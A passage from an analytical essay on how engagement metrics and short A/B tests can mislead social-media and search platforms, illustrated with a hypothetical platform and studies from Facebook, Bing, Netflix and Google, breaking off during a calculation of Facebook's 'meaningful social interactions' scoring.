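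Engagement can mislead even if users have no inner conflict. In the two-selves model, content can hold people longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the model Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar present in *On the Perils of Optimizing the Measurable*, a recommender can offer popular items, which most users mildly like, or niche items, which most dislike and a few love. Suppose one user in ten values a niche item at +9 and the rest value it at −1. A click from the enthusiast counts the same as a click from someone mildly interested, so if enthusiasts are rare enough, the recommender gets the most engagement by never showing the niche item. Starting with a mixed selection and learning who likes what gives users much more value and reduces engagement very little, provided that the platform gives enough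 weight to the future.

### When the relevance gains run out

Whether a launch cycle helps users thus depends on which kinds of change are winning its tests, and this can shift over time without anyone altering the launch criterion. Suppose that each change Plaza tests affects the feed in two ways. It makes posts more or less relevant to users by an amount r, and more or less compulsive by an amount c. Both add to engagement, but compulsion costs users twice as much as the same amount of relevance gives them:

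engagement e = r + c, user value u = r − 2c.

Let r and c vary independently around zero from one change to the next. If Plaza picks changes by their effect on engagement, the user value it can expect per unit of engagement is the slope of u on e:

slope = Cov(u, e) / Var(e) = (Var(r) − 2 Var(c)) / (Var(r) + Var(c)).

In its early years, Plaza has a poor ranker and many ways to improve it, so proposals differ much more in relevance than in compulsion. Later, after its engineers have made most of the easy relevance gains, proposals differ equally in both. The table assumes normal distributions and a perfectly accurate test of twenty variants, so the winner is 1.87 standard deviations above the average.

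| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of r | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance of c | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slope of u on e | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Correlation of u and e | 0.61 | −0.32 |
| Winner's effect on engagement | +0.59 | +0.26 |
| Winner's effect on user value | +0.41 | −0.13 |

The dashboard shows a gain in both periods, with a smaller gain in the later one, as expected of a mature product. But each late winner makes users slightly worse off, and about three of them cancel the benefit of one early winner. The slope changes sign when the variance of r falls to 0.02, twice that of c, so the harm begins while there are still relevance improvements to find.

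In its early years, Plaza might have carefully compared engagement with an expensive, trustworthy measure of user value across hundreds of launches, found a correlation of 0.61, and reasonably adopted engagement as its launch criterion. That comparison would have validated engagement only for launches like those, so Plaza could not have used it to foresee the later trouble.

People who build such metrics know about this problem. Sigerson and colleagues report that experts at a workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. One learned from notification tests, the experts said, could be very misleading for ranking tests, and even a surrogate for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change. The Google method in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) explicitly assumes a homogeneous population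 of experiments. Companies also stop obviously bad tests early, so they collect less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones.

The variances here are invented, and on a real platform the slope could rise instead. A better prediction model or a new supply of videos would raise it by making more relevance gains possible.

### Four ways to break a metric

Plaza's late launches are an example of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a metric can break its link to the goal.

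The mildest form, regressional Goodhart, happens whenever the metric is imperfect. Selecting the highest score also selects for anything besides the goal that raises the score. Say Plaza launches the best of twenty variants, one that favours sports posts, after a test that coincided with a big football tournament. Part of its lead comes from the tournament rather than from lasting value. The winner's curse works the same way, with sampling error in place of the tournament. No metric avoids the effect completely, but in this simple case the goal still improves, only by less than the metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian estimates like the one Plaza used for its winners can correct for it.

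Extremal Goodhart appears when optimisation pushes the product outside the range in which anyone checked the metric. Suppose Plaza has tried reply weights between 1 and 5 and found that more replies went with happier users. An engineer then proposes a weight of 50. That relationship may not hold at 50. The straight line that fitted the old data may have been only an approximation, or the feed may behave differently past some point, because quarrels crowd out the holiday photos and people stop posting photos at all. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, since the change in behaviour can be sharp. The late phase of the relevance example is also a case of extremal Goodhart, because selection had used up the kind of change on which Plaza had checked its metric.

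A metric can also fail well within its normal range if the company raises it in a way that doesn't advance the goal, which is called causal Goodhart. Users who get more replies on Plaza come back more often because their friends are talking to them. Plaza then adds a button that sends a ready-made "Nice!" under any post. Replies increase, but users don't have any more conversations. The correlation between replies and return visits came from friendships, which the button doesn't create. The notification sent every seven days to raise a day-7 figure fails for the same reason.

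In adversarial Goodhart, people outside the company change their behaviour to exploit the metric. If Plaza rewards replies, people who want an audience will write posts that provoke replies. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular American identity-based pages and groups, such as those for African Americans or Christians. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these administrators mainly copied content that already had high engagement. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that many ordinary publishers also complained that the company's incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. An A/B test on a small share of users will mostly miss this effect, because writers have little reason to adapt until the new weight applies to most of their audience.

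Employees can also be the adversary. A team whose bonus depends on the day-7 figure has a goal of its own, so its notification scheme is an example of both adversarial and causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together.

### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the errors in a metric matters as well as their cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the metric as the goal plus an error and examines what happens to the goal as selection on the metric gets stricter. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of the goal keeps rising, and the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates fades extremely slowly.

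The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. When the goal has a maximum and the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, stricter selection helps at first and then hurts. In the extreme, the chosen candidates are no better than random ones, because a gigantic score almost certainly comes from a gigantic error and is no guide to how good the candidate is.

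El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for such cases. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, which most analysts would consider high, that means keeping roughly the top half. Plaza launches the best one in twenty, so by this rule it would need a correlation of about 0.999. The rule doesn't apply when errors are normally distributed, so the shape of the error distribution's tail matters a great deal.

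El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a small simulation in which a recommender shows a user a hundred items, asks each time whether the next should be "higher" or "lower", and moves in that direction. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen, and the metric used to choose the recommender's step size underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate step sizes, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

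Selection can do harm even when errors aren't heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For normal distributions, they prove that selection still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error does. Plaza's early launches meet that condition, since user value has a variance of 0.13 and the error, e − u = 3c, has a variance of 0.09. In the late phase, user value has a variance of only 0.05, so the guarantee no longer holds, and selection does harm even though the errors are normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the worst outcomes and selection drives the goal to its minimum.

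They call for research into how common heavy tails are in real metrics. In product testing, bugs are a plausible source of heavy tails, because a bug can move a metric much further than any deliberate improvement.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set query share (the company's share of all searches) and revenue per search as two of their top long-term goals, so the bug would have counted as a large success by those measures.

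Users who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on advertisements more because the ads looked better next to bad results. As in the instructional-video problem from the two-selves model, users did more because each task took longer.

Kohavi and colleagues worked out what Bing should measure by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

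The total number of queries on a search engine is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. In an A/B test the company sets the number of users in each group, so only the other two factors can reflect the effect of a change. If the change helps users, sessions per user should go up, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should generally go down, because a good search engine gives the answer sooner, although a fall can also mean that people have given up. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 lifts the total to 22, the same total as a better product that brings the user back for an eleventh session. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion and advised against using queries or revenue alone.

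Their example supports the retention defence as much as it undermines engagement, because they trusted a return-based metric to expose the problem. But such metrics move slowly. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) tests a measure that predicts whether a search succeeded, with or without a click, and finds it about 2.5 times as likely as sessions per user to show a significant change. In twelve experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly, the two measures moved in the same direction in seven and in opposite directions in one, and the comparison was unclear in four. In another experiment in the paper, a ranking change lowered an older click-based metric while more users seemed to find their answer without clicking. With AI-written answers at the top of the page, a team that counted only clicks as success would reject some improvements.

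### Does engaging content tend to be worse content?

If the items that attract engagement in a feed are mostly the worse ones, any launch that gives more weight to predicted engagement will lower the quality of what people see. Cunningham and colleagues define quality as a score that an item gets regardless of who is viewing it. The score rates things like whether the item is informative, toxic or clickbait, and comes from paid raters, a trained classifier or a fixed rule. Many of their participants had found negative correlations between such scores and engagement, and said the correlations were large and caused serious problems in ranking.

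A 2019 analysis inside Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Another found that the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1–2%, drew more "bad for the world" and fewer "good for the world" answers than average in user surveys. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Studies found that each additional moral-emotional word made a tweet 12% more likely to be shared, and that posts about political opponents got about twice as many shares as posts about the writer's own side. Participants found the pattern stronger for sharing, and for political and health content.

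The ranking itself could create some of the apparent negative relationship between quality and engagement. Suppose Plaza shows a post only if its predicted engagement and its quality score add up to more than some threshold. The lower a post's quality, the more predicted engagement it needs to appear. Quality and engagement will then look negatively related among the posts that people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their participants thought there was often enough evidence to infer a real negative relationship.

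However, engagement ranking that includes quality signals can do better than no ranking. When Facebook and Instagram put users on chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. Because the ranked feeds in these comparisons already included quality signals, the results don't show how engagement ranking would do alone. Platforms have reason to keep these signals, since some quality changes reduce engagement in the first weeks but increase retention later.

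Raters' idea of quality isn't the same as user value, since many people enjoy gossip and know that it's gossip. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gets closer to users' own judgment by having young adults arrange a news feed as they would like it. Their feeds differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. The difference was largest at the top, where the engagement feed favoured popular posts over trustworthy ones, and it shrank further down because both feeds drew on the same limited pool. Still, people asked to curate the news may make more high-minded choices than what they would be glad to have read on a tired evening.

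## What do short experiments miss, and how often does it matter?

Plaza tests a ranking change for two weeks and may then keep it for years, so it matters whether the later effect has the same sign as the effect during the test. A change that raises a metric at first could end up lowering it, or the other way round. Most participants at the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up did not see these sign reversals as a common problem. They also thought that the published literature makes reversals look more common than they are, because reversals are more interesting to write about.

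Kohavi and colleagues could not find any experiment at Microsoft in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is a strict definition of a reversal, and it excludes a change with a clear early gain and a small, uncertain loss later on.

The largest public comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 1,098 variants from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms and used the first 14 days of data to predict each variant's average effect over 63 days. The prediction and the full 63 days of data led to the same verdict (significantly positive, significantly negative or neither) about 95% of the time.

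Much of this agreement comes from variants with no detectable effect. About 79% of the variants had no significant effect at 63 days, so an analyst who always answered "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The two-week predictions were non-significant for about 86.5% of variants, 7.5 percentage points more than at 63 days, so at least 7.5% of verdicts must have differed and agreement could be at most 92.5%.

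The two-week prediction picked out 65% of the variants that Netflix would have launched on 63 days of data. Of the variants it picked, 79% would also have been launched after the longer test, and none of the other 21% was significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shorter tests are probably worthwhile, because running about 53% more of them would make up for the missed winners, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks could free enough capacity for far more than that.

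The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which makes it more likely to agree with the 14-day result. Suppose a change increases viewing by one minute a day for two weeks, then reduces it by a quarter of a minute a day for the next seven weeks. The average over 63 days is (14 − 12.25)/63, or about +0.03 minutes a day, so both results could be positive even though the change has been reducing viewing for seven weeks. Systematic public evidence on how effects develop is lacking, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an open problem. Long tests are expensive, and companies tend to keep them for their most important changes.

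### Where the sign does flip

The workshop participants named three kinds of test in which reversals are more likely: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and pricing tests distorted by how far ahead people book. The first kind matters most for feeds and search engines, and several companies have found such reversals by accident or caused them deliberately.

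| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | After 1 month, impressions up by about 0.4% | After 2 years, lower overall activity |
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | At first, less time spent | After a year, more time spent than in the control group |
| YouTube lowers the score of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, watch time down by 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time higher than in the holdout group |
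| Bing deliberately shows worse search results | For 3 days, more sessions per user | After almost 2 weeks, significantly fewer |

The first row is Facebook's "minimum integrity holdout". According to Cunningham and colleagues, the largest effects came from switching off the terms that push down clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. An early gain of 0.4% would be a very good result on a mature platform, and a team that launched the change because of it would have stopped pushing down clickbait for everyone. A YouTube team that stopped its test after three weeks would have made the opposite mistake and dropped a change that was good for long-run watch time.

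Some of the evidence in the first three rows is limited. The public accounts give the direction of the later effects but not their size. Two of them come from books, and the notification result comes from Meta's own analytics blog.

The Bing experiment is much better documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million users in early 2011, in which about half of them got an older, weaker ranking algorithm. It changed the top ten results for almost every query, though the first few were often the same. From the first day, these users made over 2% more distinct queries per session because they had to search harder. Sessions per user, which Bing treats as a sign of satisfaction, also rose for three days before starting to fall. A team watching only the first few days could have concluded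 that worse results bring people back more often.

Over the whole experiment, treated users were active on only 0.3% fewer days. This average understates the effect on those who saw badly damaged results, because many treated users never did. Song and colleagues picked out about 450 queries whose results had become much worse and followed roughly 10,000 users, from both groups, who first made one of these queries after the third week. The treated users' sessions soon fell by 5% relative to the control users', and at worst by 20%. The share of their queries that only looked for a particular site, such as "facebook", also rose from around 40% a day to as much as 64%, apparently because they no longer trusted the engine with harder requests.

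Reversals can be rare among all tests and still matter a lot for users. Suppose Plaza runs 1,000 tests in a year and launches the 100 that look best. Suppose also that 20 of the tests involve a drop in quality that raises activity at first and lowers it later. Only 2% of the tests reverse, but if all 20 are among the 100 that look best, they make up 20% of the launches.

All of this evidence compares short-run with long-run behaviour. A change that made Plaza more habit-forming might raise days active at two weeks, two months and two years, and the short-run and long-run results would agree perfectly. In the two-selves model, a user's welfare could fall from 10 to 1 without the user giving up the app. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the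 platforms. In a separate survey experiment, they found evidence that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that engagement and welfare don't necessarily go together. A longer test would have given a better estimate of engagement, but wouldn't have shown which feed was better for users.

### Effects that keep growing

Even when the sign holds, the size of an effect can change enough to alter the decision. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users has a half-life of around a month, meaning that it takes about that long to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches its final level exponentially, the share it has reached by day 14 is

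1 − 2^(−14/30) = 28%,

and the average over the first fortnight is only about 15%. Plaza's two-week test would then measure roughly a seventh of the lasting effect.

Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest tested badges, the marks on an app's icon that signal something new, daily active users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Some platforms discard the first few days of data to avoid such novelty effects. Analysts can also see trends that aren't there. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which the cumulative effect climbed for four consecutive days, tempting the team to believe that users were warming to the feature. Such a climb often occurs only because early estimates are noisy and become less so as data comes in.

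The best evidence that effects grow over time comes from advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, tested whether showing Google's users more or worse ads teaches them to ignore ads. Learning is hard to measure during the test because the new ads also have an immediate effect on clicks, which is larger than the learned effect and varies with the season. So after several months they showed the test and control groups the same ads again, and any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned.

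They also tracked the learning as it happened. Each day they showed the new version, for that day only, to a fresh group of users who normally saw the old one. They compared this group with users who had seen the new version all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, so a difference in clicking reflected their different histories. Users' willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the ads they had been seeing, approaching a new level along an exponential curve.

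Google used such results to cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The work was slow, with a typical study exposing users to the new version for about three months, and it produced only a handful of data points for building a model.

Pandora, a music service, varied its ad load in a trial that lasted 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Such growth can reverse the business case even if the effect on listening keeps the same sign. Suppose Plaza shows 10% more ads per hour, and its users spend 6% less time on the app after two months and 12% less after a year. Ad views would be up 3.4% at two months (1.10 × 0.94) and down 3.2% at a year (1.10 × 0.88).

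### Predicting the long run

A common way to build a surrogate is to combine several short-term metrics into one forecast, called a surrogate index. Plaza would use data from last year's users to fit a formula that predicts each person's days active over six months from their clicks, comments and visits in the first week. It would then apply the formula to everyone in a new test. The difference between the average forecasts for the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-run effect.

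The method relies on a strong assumption. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains that the long-term outcome must be independent of the treatment among people with the same short-term outcomes. Any effect the change has on the long-term outcome must therefore already show up in what Plaza measured in the first week. Including more short-term metrics makes this more plausible. But a permanent ranking change keeps acting on people after the test, and Sigerson and colleagues note that this violates the classical assumption. Last year's users may also have behaved differently for unrelated reasons, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) warns that differences in timing and context can produce quite different trends.

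A more basic difficulty is that people who comment a lot in their first week differ from people who don't. Suppose some Plaza users simply have more free time, so that

comments = free time + chance

later visits = b × comments + free time,

where free time and chance are independent and each has a variance of 1. The number b is the real effect of one extra comment on later visits. Plaza can't observe free time, so it regresses later visits on comments and gets a slope of

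b + Cov(free time, comments)/Var(comments) = b + 1/2.

If b is 0.1, the formula's estimate is six times the real effect of comments. If b is −0.1, because the extra comments are mostly quarrels that put people off, the formula still gives +0.4 and Plaza will launch changes that drive users away. This is confounding, and it happens in practice. When researchers checked a range of observational methods against Pandora's 21-month trial, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

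Companies with enough long experiments can instead check across many past tests whether the changes with larger short-term effects also had larger long-term ones. Randomisation removes the confounding within each test, but an error remains because both effects are measured on the same users. If a treatment group happens to contain more keen users than the control group, its short-term and long-term results will both look too good.

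Suppose the true long-run effects of Plaza's changes have nothing to do with their short-run effects. Let the true short-run effects have a standard deviation of 0.2%, let the measurement error in both metrics also have a standard deviation of 0.2%, and let the two errors have a correlation of 0.6. Across many tests, the regression slope comes out at

0.6 × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3,

although the correct slope is zero. Sigerson and colleagues suggest a simple demonstration: reshuffle the users into random groups, so that no treatment has any effect, and the "effects" on different metrics will still be strongly related. Larger tests reduce the problem. Another remedy is to split each test's users in two at random and take the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that the same lucky draw can't inflate both. The method also needs at least as many long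 experiments as there are metrics in the index, and many companies don't have enough.

This is why the simplest surrogate, a short-run version of the target metric itself, is often hard to beat. An example is using days active over two weeks as a guide to days active over six months. Such a surrogate has few components that could introduce bias, and a manager can understand why it changed. The Netflix index was of this kind, predicting a metric's 63-day average from its first 14 days. The approach fails when a short test captures little or none of the target metric. A travel site gets few bookings from any one guest in two weeks, and a two-week test can't measure how many people are active monthly. The approach also works badly for revenue when more revenue now means less engagement later.

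Song and colleagues ran into a similar limit at Bing when they tried to predict whether a frequent user would search more or less next week than this week. Predictions based on the user's past number of sessions were close to chance. A model with 60 inputs, which relied heavily on clicks, was right 72% of the time. However, predicting changes in an individual's behaviour is harder than predicting the average effect of a test.

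Netflix has also built a surrogate with several components and checked it against past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates how much several launch rules would have added to the company's main long-term metric if applied to 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests Netflix expected to run. The rule based on the new surrogate did better than the existing one. Netflix adopted the surrogate and had computed it for 257 tests when the paper appeared.

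Such a check covers only the kinds of change that teams made in the past, and a team with a target can find new ones. For example, the notification sent every seven days arrives on day 7 and later on days 56 and 63. It brings people back on the day the surrogate counts but does nothing to bring them back on day 60, and it may annoy them. The forecast would then be wrong even if the statistics behind the surrogate were flawless.

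A surrogate index built from a few short-term metrics can look precise even when confounding biases it or a team has started to game the metrics. The index varies less between users than the long-run outcome does, so its confidence interval is narrower, but that interval reflects only sampling error.

### Averages over different people

An early metric can also be right for users as a whole but wrong for some of them. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) built 80 simulated A/B tests from two public datasets, one from the advertising company Criteo and one from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and compared the effect on an early metric within segments of users with the long-run effect on everyone. The two effects differed in sign in 13% of cases in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Yet launch decisions based on the best early metrics, measured across all users, were right in 100% of the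 advertising tests and 97% of the video tests.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the long-run effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests. A company that launched everything without measuring would have done equally well. The 68% also needs caution, because Amudala did not correct for the large number of comparisons and the 30 video tests all draw on only about 7,000 users. The comparison is with the long-run effect on everyone, so a mismatch in a segment doesn't prove that the change harmed that segment, but it does show that an early gain can come from some users while others move the opposite way. For example, someone who already watches a lot of video may have little room to watch more.

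Mixed effects like this can mislead a company about its overall retention. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses a model in which an A/B test shows more users staying even though the change permanently lowers the platform's retention. In a simplified version with invented numbers, Plaza gains 100 enthusiasts and 100 casual users every month. It keeps 95% of its enthusiasts and 50% of its casual users each month, so their numbers settle at 100/0.05 = 2,000 and 100/0.5 = 200. A new ranking makes the feed much better for casual users, whose retention rises to 65%, and slightly worse for enthusiasts, whose retention falls to 94%.

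| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Of today's 2,200 users, still there after 1 month | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Still there after 2 months | 1,855 | 1,852 |
| Still there after 3 months | 1,740 | 1,716 |
| Total users in the long run | 2,200 | 1,952 |

A one-month test favours the new ranking, but the ranking eventually leaves Plaza with 11% fewer users. A small loss of enthusiasts compounds because each would have stayed a long time, while most of the extra casual users soon leave. A three-month test would have caught this mistake. The paper's result is mathematical, so it gives the conditions for such a mistake but not how often companies make it.

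### Harms too small to see

Longer tests don't help much if the harm from each change is tiny. The usual way to find out how many people a test needs is to fix its power, the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even in tests that last months. To detect a change of 0.05 with a well-being survey, Plaza would need about 6,300 responses in each group, which a large platform can collect. But 0.05 is the upper end of the typical range, and some of the experiments behind that figure replaced the whole ranking system, so a single launch might have an effect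 of only 0.001.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million |

If 1% of users answer the survey, detecting the effect in the last row requires more than 1.5 billion people in each group. With 6,300 responses per group instead, a launch that lowers well-being by 0.001 has a 2.8% chance of showing a statistically significant harm and a 2.2% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, so the survey provides almost no evidence about a harm of that size.

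A hundred such launches could each go undetected and together lower well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average user from the 50th percentile to the 46th. For this to happen, the effects must add up and be in the same direction. If each effect were equally likely to be good or bad, most would cancel out, and the total would typically be about 0.01 standard deviations. The danger arises if the launch criterion favours changes that slightly harm users, as in Plaza's late phase. Detecting the combined harm by comparison with people who had received none of the hundred launches would need only 1,570 responses per group, which is one reason to keep a holdout group.

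Real surveys have mostly failed to detect any effect. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change to its ranking, the shift to "meaningful social interactions", using a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so it is decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document that describes measures of how users feel about the company as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. Running a test for longer may not help, since Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage effect did not shrink as the test went on.

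Averages also dilute serious harm to a small group. If a new ranking shows more diet videos, most people may not care, but someone with an eating disorder may be badly affected. If the ranking lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations for 1% of users and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.005 standard deviations, which takes about 630,000 responses per group to detect. If Plaza knew who the vulnerable users were, it would need only 63 of them in each group. But it may not know, and may have good privacy reasons not to try to find out.

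At the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe, some platforms said they frequently saw large differences in effect by country, age or how often people used the product, while others thought most ranking changes had fairly similar proportional effects on everyone. One practical response is to focus on the most exposed users, as YouTube researchers have done in work on reducing the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of viewers rather than by the average viewer. A two-week test will also often miss users who open Plaza once a month, and it will miss anyone who has already left.

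### When the comparison group changes too

An A/B test misses anything that affects both groups equally. On a social network, that can include much of a ranking change's effect. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. Their friends, whose feeds the researchers hadn't changed, presumably saw less toxicity as a result.

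The same can happen with harm. Suppose Plaza's reply weight has a direct effect d on the people who have it, and also makes them quarrelsome enough to spoil the feed for everyone they know. If the whole of Plaza had the new weight, this spillover would change each person's activity by s. During a test in which a fraction p of users have the weight, and friendships cut across the two groups at random,

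treatment group: d + p·s

control group: p·s

measured difference: d

effect of a full launch: d + s.

The spillover cancels out in the comparison. If d is +0.25% and s is −0.4%, the test correctly measures a gain of 0.25%, but the launch reduces Plaza's activity by 0.15%. Adding users or running the test longer won't fix this as long as the groups remain mixed.

The incentive for creators also barely changes during a test. If the new weight triples the reach of provocative posts and 1% of users have it, a provocative writer gains about 2% more reach. After a full launch, the gain is 200%, which people who write for money will notice. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) describes clickbait publishers who appeared in Myanmar "overnight" once Facebook began paying for articles that carried its ads. They ran mostly plagiarised content across clusters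 of up to dozens of Facebook pages and could make thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. An experiment on viewers before those publishers arrived would have measured only how people reacted to the articles already in circulation. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the same limitation in search advertising, where a test on users can't measure how advertisers and publishers respond.

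In the best-known academic experiments on feeds, which Meta and outside researchers ran around the 2020 US election, some users received a mostly chronological feed for three months, and their political attitudes barely changed. Iyer argues in *What can we learn from the first studies* that the experiments don't address the strongest criticism of engagement ranking, which is that it gives people a reason to produce divisive content. The vast majority of users still had feeds ranked by engagement, so publishers kept writing for them, and the users with chronological feeds saw posts from the same publishers.

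The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* goes further and argues that such experiments should detect only a small fraction of social media's cumulative effect, partly because Facebook had already sharply cut the amount of partisan content by then. If so, their results are consistent even with social media having caused all of the growth in US polarisation. The essay doesn't conclude that it did, since other kinds of evidence suggest that social media probably accounts for less than half of the growth. The main reason is that polarisation had already been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

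## What do the records of real launches show?

Companies rarely publish their launch decisions. A few have become public because employees leaked documents, lawyers obtained them for a lawsuit or, in one case, the company wrote about its own mistake. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes part of the largest leak, more than 1,300 internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen shared in 2021. Haugen had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, so the collection probably contains more launches that worried people than ones that went well.

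### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, Facebook's users commented on, liked and reshared posts less than they used to. That December, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly drew up a plan to refocus its News Feed on a new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave points for each kind of response to a post. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the point values from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total for whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

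Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 as a way to improve well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), posted the month before, cited some supporting research, in which people benefited from talking one-to-one with others on the platform, especially close friends, but not from broadcasting status updates alone.

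Internal memos show a second motive, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave Facebook altogether. People were writing fewer original posts every year, and nothing the company tried had reversed this. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The two motives are compatible, and an employee in a training video gave both, speaking of an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

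The launch worked by Facebook's own metrics. In tests from August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly rose.

It is harder to say whether users were better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 holdback test, MSI ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 20% of users had given that rating before, the increase would be one more person in every thousand, and a survey would need about 2.5 million answers per group to detect it reliably. Other measures, such as whether the feed was relevant or showed people who mattered to the user, changed so little that the results were barely statistically significant or not significant. The survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, although improving it was the announced purpose of the change.

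Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many of those users felt that their feeds had got worse. This may not contradict the small gain in the holdback test, because a holdback test can't detect harm that affects everyone's feed equally. Repeated surveys can detect a general decline, but their results may also reflect other things that happened that summer.

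One thing that could have spoiled everyone's feed is a change in what people posted. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was beating everything else his company made. His example was a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the list earned

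16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points

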